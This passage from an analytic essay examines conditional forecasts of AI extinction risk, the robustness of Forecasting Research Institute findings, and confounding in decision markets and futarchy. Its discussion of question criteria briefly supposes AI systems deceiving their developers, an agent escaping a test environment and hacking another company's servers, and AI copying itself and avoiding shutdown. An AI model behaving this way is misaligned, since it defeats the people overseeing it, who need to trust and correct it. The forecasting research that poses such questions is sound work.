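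FRI therefore asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of the four signs: disempowerment, feasible pathogens, mass deaths with an inadequate response, and a shutdown for power-seeking. Seven of them answered between February and May 2024. Their averaged answers implied a chance of extinction of about 10% if all four signs appeared and about 0.3% if none did. These are 10.7 and 0.3 times the chance their answers implied before it was known which signs would appear.

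McCaslin and colleagues also published a simpler tree with only the pathogens and the mass deaths. The superforecasters gave a 2.8% chance that both would happen, and put the risk of extinction at 6.2% if they did. If neither happened, they expected the risk to fall by about half.

The starting point for these comparisons is 0.94%, nearly four times the average from July 2023. Part of the rise comes from averaging the scenarios and their risks separately, and part from two people who roughly quadrupled their estimates. McCaslin and colleagues say that events in the intervening months or working through the scenarios may have caused these changes.

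Both changes are larger than the group had expected, on average, from learning that developers had shut down a power-seeking AI. If estimates can quadruple within a year for reasons nobody has identified, it will be hard to tell in 2030 whether a warning sign caused a given change of mind.

### One respondent's answer

Among the questions with a 2030 deadline, the one about disempowerment ranked first because of a single superforecaster. This person gave disempowerment a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. They therefore put the chance of both at 0.5% × 10%, or 0.05%, which is half of their overall estimate for extinction. These estimates are coherent, and they score 25% on FRI's measure.

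The score is also very sensitive to a number nobody can know well. If the same person had said 5% instead of 10%, the answer would have scored about 10%, and the group's average would have fallen by 1.9 percentage points, which is more than any other 2030 question scored.

The other seven superforecasters thought disempowerment more likely, at 18% on average, but it would have changed their estimates little. Three would not have changed their estimates at all, and one would have lowered theirs. If disempowerment happened, the average superforecaster's estimate would rise by a factor of 13.4 with the outlier included, but would stay about the same (a factor of about 1.0) without it.

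One person's score of 25% has a large effect on the comparison with platform questions. FRI's published average for the eight scores is 3.55%, so they total 28.4%. Without the 25%, the other seven people's scores total 3.4%, or about 0.5% each.

| | With the outlier | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment question | 3.55% | 0.5% |
| Average of the seven 2030 interview questions | 1.22% | 0.78% |
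| Average of the six 2030 platform questions | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Ratio | 10 | 6.5 |

The rounded averages give a ratio of ten, but FRI reports nine, probably because it weighted the answers differently. Removing one outlier answer, while keeping that person's other answers, cuts the advantage by about a third and moves disempowerment from first to fifth among the 2030 interview questions. The report gives no p-value without the outlier, so it is unclear whether the difference would remain statistically significant.

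The eleven-fold advantage among later questions is less robust because it depends heavily on the question about a million deaths, which also scored high because of one strong opinion. Without it, the remaining five interview questions average 0.60% and the four platform questions 0.13%, a ratio of between four and five.

McCaslin and colleagues defend keeping the outliers. They found no sign of a slip such as a misplaced decimal point, and they argue that one unusual person in a group of eight may represent a real faction among forecasters in general. That is a reasonable argument for reporting the mean, but it would be more convincing if the person had held the view consistently. In a quick first round two months earlier, the same superforecaster's answer to the identically worded disempowerment question scored only 1.8%. The score for their answer on pathogens fell from 43% in that round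 to 1.2%, although FRI had rewritten that question in between.

The other superforecasters were inconsistent too. Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between their scores in the first round and in the main survey was 0.03, which means almost no relationship. Revenue growth scored zero with all of them in the first round, then came second among the 2030 questions in the main survey. They had about a minute per question in the first round and about 20 minutes in the main survey, so the later answers may be better. For questions with later deadlines the correlation was 0.99, but this probably reflects a few large scores that stayed large. Among the four lowest-scoring questions, the correlation was between 0.1 and 0.4.

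As a result, the order of the questions means little. After correcting for multiple comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two individual questions in either group. Still, they used the order to pick questions for their Metaculus series, taking the four with the highest superforecaster averages. Two of the four were chosen because of one respondent each, and the question on revenue growth had scored zero in the first round.

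The broader finding depends less on the outlier's answer. Without it, nine interview questions would still score higher than every platform question, since disempowerment would still score about 0.5%. If we compare medians instead of averages, interview questions score 0.68% and platform questions about 0.13%, a ratio of roughly five.

### How FRI chose the questions

The 13 interview questions were not a representative sample of the 75, because FRI used the quick first round to find promising ones. The same superforecasters rated questions in that round and in the main survey. FRI picked the platform questions for their popularity, without any such test. The interview questions were therefore likely to have some advantage even if interviews are no better than platforms at producing good questions.

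FRI drew two of the 13 interview questions at random from those that had done badly in the first round. These two averaged 0.14% in the main survey, about the same as the platform questions' 0.12%, so interview questions that nobody had picked out as promising were apparently no better than popular platform questions.

But the same raters' preferences can't explain the whole gap. FRI also asked five colleagues and collaborators who knew the worried experts well to stand in for them in the first round. Four of the 13 questions were included mainly because these stand-ins rated them highly, and those four averaged 0.69% with the superforecasters, more than five times the platform average. Selection by the superforecasters may also have mattered less than it seems for the 2030 questions, because their first-round scores were poor predictors of their later ones.

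The interviews seem to have produced both good and bad questions, and much of their advantage seems to have come from selecting the good ones. A fairer test would screen the interview and platform questions in the same way. FRI had already collected 265 platform questions, and the best ten might have done much better than ten popular ones.

The stand-ins were poor judges of which 2030 questions the experts would find informative, though they did moderately well on later questions. The 2030 questions the stand-ins liked tended to score badly with the experts, while the purchasing question, one of the two random picks, came second. McCaslin and colleagues conclude that the experts might have preferred many of the 2030 questions that FRI left out. The experts' rankings could therefore omit some of the best questions in the set, which is a reason not to treat "no aligned AGI" as the question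 that matters most to the experts.

The process also took a lot of work, including 24 one-hour interviews and a team to turn the ideas into precise questions. The experts were happy to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions afterwards, which is partly why so few did. For future studies, McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview, and perhaps using language models for some of the work.

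### The questions since 2023

The forecasts are now two to three years old. None of the 2030 deadlines has arrived, but several of the questions can resolve Yes early, and the exact criteria matter more than the labels. FRI's question about a "deceptive AI warning shot" by 2030 is an example. The report's short summary describes it as a finding of deception "after a costly incident", but the full criteria allow three routes to a Yes:

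- An AI from one of the top three laboratories does something its designers didn't intend, and an official or company investigation reports that it acted, or may have acted, deceptively towards the people who built or deployed it.
- Such an AI causes at least $10,000 of damage, and a panel of experts concludes that it was hiding its plans or deceiving people about them.
- A top laboratory publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively.

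A laboratory that caught its own model lying in a safety test and published the result might be enough to satisfy the third route, even without any damage or accident. The superforecasters gave the question a 32% chance of resolving Yes and would have roughly tripled their estimates of extinction on average if it did, while the experts gave it 66% and would hardly have changed theirs. A superforecaster who was picturing a damaging deception in the outside world might not react that way to a paragraph in a safety report. P(U|c) depends on how c comes true, and a question with several routes to Yes combines mild events with serious ones.

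The power-seeking question has a similar problem. It resolves Yes if developers try to disable or destroy an AI of their own that cost at least $5 million, after it does at least one thing on a list. The list includes hacking, manipulating people, taking control of a bank account, and trying to get around its developers' restrictions, all without being told to.

Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and hacks into another company's servers. Hacking is on the list, and nobody has to show that the agent was seeking power. But the criteria also require the developer to try to disable or destroy the system. Ending the test, pausing training or delaying a release might not count, because the same model could be back in use a month later, and the criteria don't say how permanent the shutdown has to be. The deception question would instead require a finding that the agent had hidden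 what it was doing or misled people about it. An incident could therefore be alarming and widely reported without resolving either question.

Other questions depend on people doing things decades from now. The question about heavy spending and poor prospects for safety has a deadline of 2070, but its criteria apply within three years of total world spending on computing for machine learning reaching $1 trillion, which could happen much sooner. A panel nominated by the people who led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2022 must then say whether alignment looks difficult. The pathogen question and the one about a million deaths also need expert panels. If nobody convenes these panels, the questions will be hard to resolve even if the facts are clear.

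Even clean resolutions wouldn't test the ratings directly. POM VOI measures how much people *expect* to learn from an answer, and they may be wrong about both that and the risk itself. McCaslin and colleagues say there is little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately over such long periods, since most studies of forecasting cover two years or less. They also don't know whether people forecast conditional questions accurately. Many of their respondents at first gave answers that broke the rules of probability, and FRI had to ask them to revise.

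The researchers propose returning to the participants after the 2030 questions resolve to see whether their estimates of extinction risk change as they predicted. For example, one superforecaster said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 10% if AI had disempowered people by 2030. If that happens, the researchers could ask whether they did. FRI has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, which end soon enough to check whether the forecasts were accurate.

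## Other studies that use conditional forecasts to explain disagreement

FRI has also asked people who disagree about AI risk to look for the best questions together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 people did this in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier FRI tournament. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. FRI found this group with help from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

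In this kind of project, called an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents show that they can describe each other's views fairly, then try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The participants argued on a private forum and in one-to-one video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

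### The questions they came up with

FRI and the participants produced about 250 ideas for indicator questions that would resolve by 2030. The participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising questions and about an hour on each of four others, one of which ran to 2070. The table shows each group's median POM VOI, the same measure of informativeness as in the interview study.

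| Question, by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Most people who have studied alignment carefully accept a theoretical solution | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
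| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least a 5% chance | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The interview study had found a similar split, with experts more interested in alignment and superforecasters in concrete harms. This is only weak confirmation, because many of the same experts took part in both studies and FRI considered ideas from the interviews for this one.

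The new finding is that each group's top question is about whether people like themselves will change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants probably saw such a change as a sign of important new evidence, and were not simply following their peers. That makes sense, but such a question does little to explain the disagreement, because it doesn't specify what the new evidence would be.

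The participants gave P(c) and P(U|c) for each question, and FRI calculated the other branch from the law of total probability:

P(U|not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)] / [1 − P(c)].

This saves time and makes the four numbers coherent, but it can make an irrelevant question look important. Suppose someone first puts P(U) at 10%, then thinks harder and settles on 13%. They believe c is 50% likely and has no bearing on U, so they enter 13% for the "if yes" branch. If the researchers still use the old 10%, the formula gives 7% for the "if no" branch, and c seems to nearly double the risk.

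Some answers also changed a lot when people had more time. FRI asked the evaluators' question in both rounds with almost the same wording. The concerned group's median probability that it would resolve Yes was 40% after ten minutes and 25% after an hour. Both rounds also had a question about AI killing growing numbers of people in separate incidents. In the quick round, the concerned group's median risk of catastrophe was 37% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. In the longer round, it was 17% if it happened and still 23% if it didn't. So the event went from raising the median risk to lowering it, though differences in wording may explain part of the change.

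Several questions were about policies. The concerned group put the risk at 9% if countries enforced an international pause in AI research of at least six months, and at about 22% if they didn't. The sceptics' figures were 0.09% and 0.10%. A US law requiring tests before AI systems are released made no difference to the median person's forecast in either group. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that most participants seem to have considered everything they would infer about the world from news of a policy, so these figures don't isolate the policy's own effect.

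### How much the best question would settle

FRI also used the *value of discrimination* (VOD), which measures how much a question's answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people, because a question can matter to both without reducing their disagreement. With 11 people on each side, there were 121 pairs, and the evaluators' question was the best of the 2030 questions by this measure for 49 of them. For the median pair, FRI expected its answer to remove 5.35% of the disagreement.

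The two people in that pair have the aliases Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who is concerned.

| | P(c) | P(U) | P(U\|c) | P(U\|not c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

They start 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, the gap grows to about 30.3 points, and if they don't, it shrinks to 19.2. To average the two gaps, FRI used a probability between Blake's and Yael's, 22.2%, which gives an expected gap of 21.7 points. The question therefore removes about one point. (Rosenberg and colleagues say 1.22 points, apparently because they applied the 5.35%, which comes from a logarithmic measure, to the gap in percentage points.)

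Yael doesn't expect to become less worried. Weighted by Yael's own 31.5%, the two branches average 22.9%, exactly where Yael started. They average less only because FRI gave the bad news a lower probability than Yael did. Since Blake's forecast hardly moves, the expected reduction is roughly

(31.5% − 22.2%) × (30.5% − 19.4%) = 1.0 percentage point.

If Blake and Yael had agreed on P(c), the first bracket would have been zero. Two coherent people who agree on how likely c is cannot expect its answer to reduce the gap between them, measured in percentage points, because both expect that, on average, neither forecast will move. The evaluators' question does well partly because the two groups disagreed about its answer, with the median concerned participant giving it a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

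By the same arithmetic, some questions are expected to increase disagreement. Riley, who is concerned, put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, and Claire, a sceptic, put it at one in a billion. Riley thought there was a 20% chance that the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Riley's own estimate would fall to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire thought there was a 1% chance that they would, and Claire's own estimate would stay the same either way. This time the sceptic thought the reassuring result was less likely, so FRI expected the disagreement to grow by about 10%.

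The most informative question for the concerned group, with a median score of 8.93%, had a later deadline. It was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower risk, and four saw no difference. Some took rapid growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

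Nobody knows how much of the disagreement the answers to the 2030 questions would resolve together, because FRI did not ask for forecasts that assumed several answers at once. It later did so with the four warning signs.

### Why most of the disagreement remained

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that the two sides misunderstood each other. In a survey at the end, each group summarised the other's best arguments much as that group had. Some participants still complained that their opponents had missed the point, and someone can repeat an argument without appreciating how strong it is.

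They found more support for the idea that the two groups have different long-term expectations. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically useful mental work by 2100 (a median of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics). But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Many sceptics thought robots would lag behind, some important tasks would still need people, and killing everyone would be very hard.

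FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' first three figures add up to nearly 40% because they are medians.) On this evidence, much of the disagreement is about when things will go wrong. The agreement in the last row is less impressive than it looks, though, because that row combines extinction with much milder outcomes.

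The last explanation is that the two groups reason differently about the world in general. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the observation that many species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. This explanation fits what the participants wrote, but FRI could not measure how much of the gap it accounts for. A version of the study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

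### Forecasts as the parameters of a model

Molly's proposal from the first section treats a person's conditional forecasts as the *parameters* of their model of the world, the numbers someone else would need to reproduce their reasoning. This goes further than comparing answers to a fixed list of questions, because two people can compare their models and see whether they disagree about how likely an event is, what it would mean, or whether it matters at all.

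Molly ranks questions by *mutual information* to find the important parameters. Mutual information compares the probabilities a person gives to combinations of two events with what those probabilities would be if the events were unrelated. When the person's answers are coherent, it equals the *value of information* (VOI), the quantity that FRI turns into a percentage in its POM VOI scores.

Suppose someone thinks a firm has a 10% chance of going bankrupt, and a 50% chance of losing its biggest customer. They put bankruptcy at 18% if the customer leaves and 2% if it stays. The chance of both events is then 9%, where it would be 5% if they were unrelated. Doing the same for the other three combinations gives

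0.09 ln(0.09/0.05) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.05) + 0.41 ln(0.41/0.45) + 0.49 ln(0.49/0.45) = 0.040 nats.

That is 12% of the person's uncertainty about bankruptcy. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that the founder retires, and that bankruptcy is 12% likely if so and 8% likely if not. This question scores 0.0022 nats, or 0.7% of the uncertainty. The gap between the branches is a quarter as wide, but the score is about 18 times lower, so the measure gives much higher scores to the few questions that would change a forecast a lot.

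Molly's formula doesn't require someone's estimates to be coherent. If thinking about a question changes their estimate of U, Molly counts the question as informative. But this mixes up thinking about a question with learning its answer. If the person in the example considers some third question and now says 13% on both branches, the answer makes no difference to them, so they have no reason to wait for it. Scored against their original 10%, the question still gets 0.0046 nats, twice as much as the founder's retirement. It might be worth asking in an interview, since considering it changed their estimate.

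Molly also raises the deeper difficulty that people may divide up the problem in different ways. One person may believe that a government is either competent or not, and so treat its handling of a pandemic and of a banking crisis as signs of the same thing. Another may see them as separate. For the first person, both questions could score highly on their own even though the second adds almost nothing once the first has been answered. Molly suggests having each person forecast the questions in the other's tree and using the answers to start a discussion. That would show where the two trees differ, but not which division of the problem is better.

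### Does working through the details help?

FRI's experiment with conditional trees on baseball might have tested some of this, but its results appear to be unpublished. In such an experiment, a forecaster could say how likely a team is to win if it leads after three innings, then give a new forecast once it does. Comparing the two forecasts over a few hundred games would show whether people change their minds as much as they said they would.

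In *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, Kelly (2015) ran 19 experiments with 10,895 people and 724 professional games. People who also predicted details, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting more general outcomes, such as who would win. Kelly ruled out inattention, tiredness and thinking too hard as explanations. The result counts against assuming, as Molly's example might suggest, that spelling out the parts improves an estimate. It doesn't refute conditional trees, because predicting the number of hits is different from estimating how likely a win is *given* that number.

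### Cheaper ways to find questions

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a simpler and less expensive method than interviews and weeks of debate. The software company Cultivate Labs developed it from techniques used in US intelligence. A team starts with a broad issue, lists the *drivers* that influence it, splits these into narrower ones if necessary, and chooses *signals*, which are events or statistics that people can forecast. For example, if the issue is whether a country will have enough electricity in 2035, one driver might be new power stations, and a signal might be how many the government approves next year.

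Experts and managers then help combine the forecasts into a report, a dashboard or an index. The method should take less work because it needs no conditional forecasts. But without them, nobody states how much a signal would change their view of the main issue, so a team could track a dozen signals without finding out that ten of them hardly matter.

Language models could write some of the indicator questions. In a small contest in 2023, judges who didn't know who had written each question found those from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 more informative, on average, than other participants' questions. Molly, who helped run the contest, says the result needs a more rigorous test.

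The largest recent effort, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), instead presents a system that writes questions for testing AI forecasters. The system turned news articles and company forecasts into 14,073 questions, then used AI agents to check them for quality and ambiguity and to test whether another agent could resolve them. Removing duplicates left 1,499. Bosse and colleagues report that about 96% are clear and verifiable, compared with about 92% on Metaculus.

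That figure comes from a forecaster who resolved 100 of the questions by hand and found that three should be annulled. It doesn't measure whether a question is informative in FRI's sense. When outside forecasters judged 149 of the questions, they accepted about three-quarters, rejecting 17% as trivial or uninteresting and 8% as flawed. Even the accepted questions might not be informative about a larger question.

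Bosse and colleagues came closer to testing informativeness with a second experiment. For each of 500 questions, an AI agent wrote three to five smaller questions meant to help answer it. GPT-5 researched and forecast these, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results in its forecast of the main question. Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. When the researchers resampled the data to check how much luck could matter, the forecasts that used the smaller questions scored better in 94% of the resamples.

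This is the opposite of what Kelly found with people, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The smaller questions came with extra research, some of it two days more recent, and the study didn't test the same amount of extra research without them. The final forecasts also used predicted answers to the smaller questions, whereas VOI is about what people would learn from the real answers. Bosse and colleagues leave conditional questions to future work, although at least one of their 1,499 questions is already conditional: if the US government shuts down, will at least three states pay to keep national parks open?

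## Whether a conditional forecast can guide a decision

As the Bing example showed, P(A|B) may differ from the probability A would have if someone deliberately brought about B, whatever would have happened otherwise. Statisticians write this second probability as P(A|do(B)), where "do" marks the intervention.

### The town below the dam

An imaginary town lies below a dam. When the dam's operator expects a storm, they usually open the spillway early to make room in the reservoir, which halves the chance of a flood. The table covers 1,000 weeks.

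| | Weeks | Floods |
|---|---|---|
| Storm, spillway opened | 160 | 40 |
| Storm, spillway kept shut | 40 | 20 |
| No storm, spillway opened | 40 | 0 |
| No storm, spillway kept shut | 760 | 0 |

The town floods in 40 of the 200 weeks when the spillway is open, or 20%, and in 20 of the other 800, or 2.5%. Forecasters who gave those two percentages would be coherent and perfectly calibrated. But a mayor who compared the percentages might conclude that opening the spillway makes a flood eight times as likely, and order the operator to keep it shut. The town would then face all 200 storms with a full reservoir and have 100 floods instead of 60.

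The storm is a *common cause*: it makes the operator more likely to open the spillway and the river more likely to flood. A storm brings a flood 25% of the time if the spillway is open. There are storms in 80% of the weeks when the operator opens it, but in only 20% of all weeks, so

P(flood|opened) = 25% × 80% = 20%

P(flood|do(open)) = 25% × 20% = 5%.

The same calculation for a shut spillway gives 2.5% and 10%. Opening the spillway halves the risk, but the two branches would not show this however careful the forecasters were.

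### Who noticed the problem

Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed futarchy, calls this *decision selection bias* and says he was giving talks about it in 1999. His 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, warn that if traders think the decision maker will use information they lack, prices can imply advice that contradicts what the traders know. He thought such cases were uncommon.

In 2015 the LessWrong user Anders_H made the point more generally in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. In his example, American voters want to know whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. Clinton wins in three of seven equally likely states of the world and Bush wins in the other four, with an attack in one of Clinton's three and one of Bush's four. The conditional probabilities of an attack are therefore 1/3 and 1/4, and voters who followed them would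 choose Bush. But the election result doesn't cause or prevent the attack in any of the seven states, so the causal probability is 2/7 for both candidates. The conditional probabilities differ because whether Kim Jong-un has been overthrown affects both who wins and whether there is an attack.

Anders_H's market had this problem even though it had a share for each combination of winner and outcome and no cancelled bets. Dividing one price by another, as in BoltonBailey's four-way design, therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

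In 2022, play-money traders put the chance of a nuclear weapon being launched in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and other prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. The blogger Dynomight, who discussed these prices in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, thought a no-fly zone probably could lead to a nuclear war. But declaring one would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and likely to take other risks, so the prices don't show how much of the difference comes from the no-fly zone itself.

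Putting the condition earlier than the outcome helps only a little. If traders bet on a company's share price in two years, conditional on its chief executive being fired next month, a later fall in the price can't have caused the firing. But the firing might happen because a billionaire who hates the chief executive has bought the company and plans to ruin it. Firing a bad chief executive would then be bad news about the company even if the firing itself helped.

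### When the market makes the decision

Anders_H and the people he discussed this with thought a conditional market would definitely work if the government promised in advance to choose whichever option the market favoured and to cancel the bets on the other. Only the price could then influence the choice, so the choice would have no hidden cause.

Dynomight disagreed. In the 2022 post, a blogger reads appeals from banned commenters only if traders think an appeal has more than a 25% chance of succeeding. One appeal is trading at 30%, and a trader thinks it should be at 20%. If the trader is right, others will probably push the price below 25%, and the blogger will cancel the bets. If the trader is wrong, the price will probably stay above 25% and the bets will stand. People who think an appeal is weak can therefore lose money but hardly ever make any, so they don't bet, and the price ends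 up too high.

Dynomight returned to the argument in June 2025 with an example about two coins, and BoltonBailey turned it into a real market on Manifold. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, quotes the rules from Dynomight's account of the experiment that August:

- Coin A lands heads 60% of the time.
- Coin B is a trick coin. There is a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails.
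- Everyone learns which kind coin B is 24 hours before trading ends.
- Whichever coin has the higher price at the end is flipped, and its shares pay out if it lands heads. Traders get their money back on the other coin.

Before the announcement, coin A is very slightly the better choice. But someone who buys a share in coin B for q dollars can't lose. If coin B always lands heads, its price will rise to nearly $1, it will be flipped, and the share will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, coin A will be flipped, and the buyer will get a refund. The expected profit is 59% × (1 − q), which is positive at any price below $1.

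Dynomight predicted that traders would bid coin B above coin A, and they did. According to the newsletter post *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, they bid coin B up to 90% fairly quickly. Another user created derivative markets on the two coins, hoping to correct the price, but the gap remained.

As a conditional probability, 90% is too low, because coin B is flipped only if it always lands heads, which makes P(heads|flipped) 100%. But if someone simply chose coin B, the chance of heads would be 59%, so 90% is a very bad estimate of what would happen.

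The early prices would have misled anyone who acted on them, but the traders went on to make a good choice. Once they know what coin B is, they choose it if it always lands heads and coin A otherwise, so the chosen coin lands heads 59% + 41% × 60%, or about 84%, of the time. Dynomight anticipates this objection with a second version, in which traders may have to choose before anyone knows what coin B is. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market ends at once, and a 1 in 30 chance that everyone learns what coin B is.

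The announcement now has an even chance of coming before the end. If coin B has the higher price, it will be flipped unless it always lands tails *and* the announcement comes first. Its fair price is

0.59 / (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.5) = 74%.

Coin A's fair price is still 60%, so if the market ends early, it picks the worse coin. The coins differ by only one percentage point here, but the error could be much larger. By the same formula, traders would price coin B above coin A even if coin B had only a 43% chance of always landing heads.

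### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepts that both versions give badly biased prices, but he says people can and should avoid the sequence they share, in which traders set a price, then information arrives, then somebody decides. When nobody knows when the decision will come, as in the second version, he would hold a new market just before each time the decision might be made, with three options: coin A, coin B, or wait. A share in coin B would then pay out only if the coin were flipped at that point, before anyone learned more, so it would be worth 59 cents.

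He usually advises letting people who know what the decision maker knows trade in the market, and clearly announcing when the decision will be made. *Decision Selection Bias*, another of his posts, adds that the organisers should measure prices over a short, known period and pay traders more for information just before that period, so that nobody holds information back until it begins.

The town below the dam would benefit if the operator's weather forecaster traded just before each decision, because everyone would then know when a storm was coming. In stormy weeks, the market would put the chance of a flood at 25% with the spillway open and 50% with it shut, so the mayor would leave it open.

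Having decision makers bet in the market works less well when the hidden cause is their own character. NATO's leaders are not going to bet on a nuclear war, and they may not know how they would behave in one. Letting the market decide would stop their character from influencing the decision, but few governments would agree to it. People deciding whether to sue or invade also have strong reasons to hide their plans.

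Hanson still thinks the problem is rare. He illustrates it with a company whose board knows exactly what its shares will be worth with and without the chief executive, while traders know only the range of possibilities. He chose that range as a worst case, and most of the other ranges he drew caused no harm. This is little evidence of how often real decisions resemble the worst case. Hanson says that theory has limits and hopes to run laboratory experiments.

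The Manifold newsletter defended futarchy on similar grounds. It compared the coin experiment to a gerrymandered election, which is a real problem with voting but not a reason to abandon it. It also listed three artificial features of the experiment: traders knew the exact odds, they knew that the truth about one option would come out before the market closed, and the market alone determined the result. The bias doesn't depend on the first feature, because traders only need to expect that some news will arrive, as is normal in any market that stays open for months. The experiment is good evidence that traders respond to the incentive Dynomight described, but it doesn't indicate how large the bias usually is.

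The same newsletter reports a test that went better for futarchy. A user called Tumbles played rock-paper-scissors against Manifold's traders. In each round, Tumbles locked in a move, then opened a market on whether the traders would win the whole match if they played rock, paper or scissors. The traders played the move with the highest price. Tumbles could bet too, except in the last 12 hours. The traders won 4–3, but someone choosing moves at random would win such a match half the time, and the writer didn't take the result very seriously.

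### A profit from the worse option

A clear deadline doesn't solve every problem. Othman and Sandholm, computer scientists cited in *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), showed that a trader with full information and no stake in the decision can sometimes profit by getting a worse option chosen.

For example, a company might decide to adopt whichever of two plans has the higher market price. Plan X has a 65% chance of success and is priced at 65%, while Plan Y has a 60% chance but is priced at only 30%. The last trader knows all this. Raising Y to its correct price of 60% would earn the trader nothing, because the company would still choose X and cancel the bets on Y. Raising it to 66% would make the company choose Y. Under a common formula for automated market makers, the trader would pay an average of about 48 cents a share for shares worth 60 cents. The trader would expect to profit, but the company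 would adopt a plan with a 60% chance of success instead of 65%.

Traders in this case aren't rewarded for pricing the losing option accurately. Hanson's sequence doesn't explain the problem, because no news arrives between the price and the decision. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this incentive problem is general, and Chen and colleagues later found a solution. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) states their theorem that a decision market gives traders a strict incentive to be honest if and only if the decision is random and every option has some chance of being chosen.

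Rewards also have to be larger for options that are less likely to be chosen, so that the expected reward stays the same. Dynomight suggested a similar scheme for the banned commenters, in which the blogger would read one in ten of the appeals priced below 25%, and the bets on those would be ten times as large.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that a decision maker who chooses at random can still give most of the probability to the option with the best forecast, and that traders don't need to know the exact rule as long as they trust that no option has been ruled out. But the decision maker must sometimes choose an option with a worse forecast. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid this by scoring people on observable proxies for the consequences, so that their scores no longer depend on which option was chosen.

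### What a random decision buys, and what it costs

Dynomight describes a simpler method, which was already well known in 2022. The decision maker rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision maker chooses freely, with the market prices as a guide. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and the decision maker chooses by coin toss.

In the dam example, the operator would toss a coin in 5% of weeks. Storms would be equally common whether the coin said open or shut, so the fair prices would be 5% and 10%, the true causal probabilities. A mayor who learned from them to open the spillway in all other weeks would expect 51.25 floods in 1,000 weeks. Opening it every week would give 50. The experiment therefore costs 1.25 floods, which is the chance of randomizing, times the half of the tosses that go the wrong way, times the difference between the options:

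5% × 1/2 × 5 percentage points = 0.125 percentage points.

That is a small loss if the alternative is a mistaken ban and 100 floods. But a random decision would be much harder to defend to the people whose homes flooded because of it, and Dynomight hopes that NATO won't decide on no-fly zones this way.

Hanson suggests randomizing in one direction only, because dropping a good change at random usually does less harm than making a bad one. A futarchy might randomly reject 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. A reader asked him whether the bets would then have to be conditional on the rejection being random. They would, and the dam example shows why if opening the spillway is the change and someone vetoes 5% of the openings at random.

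| Bets that count | Flood if opened | Flood if shut |
|---|---|---|
| All weeks, no vetoes | 20% | 2.5% |
| All weeks, with vetoes | 20% | 3.0% |
| Opened weeks and vetoed weeks only | 20% | 40% |
| Weeks decided by coin toss | 5% | 10% |

With vetoes but no change in the betting rules, the "if shut" price hardly moves, because the ten vetoed weeks are pooled with the 800 in which the operator would have kept the spillway shut anyway. If the "if shut" bets count only in vetoed weeks, the comparison is fair, because storms are equally common in the weeks when the operator opened the spillway and the weeks when a veto kept it shut. The risks are higher than in the last row because these are mostly stormy weeks, but in both rows opening the spillway halves the risk.

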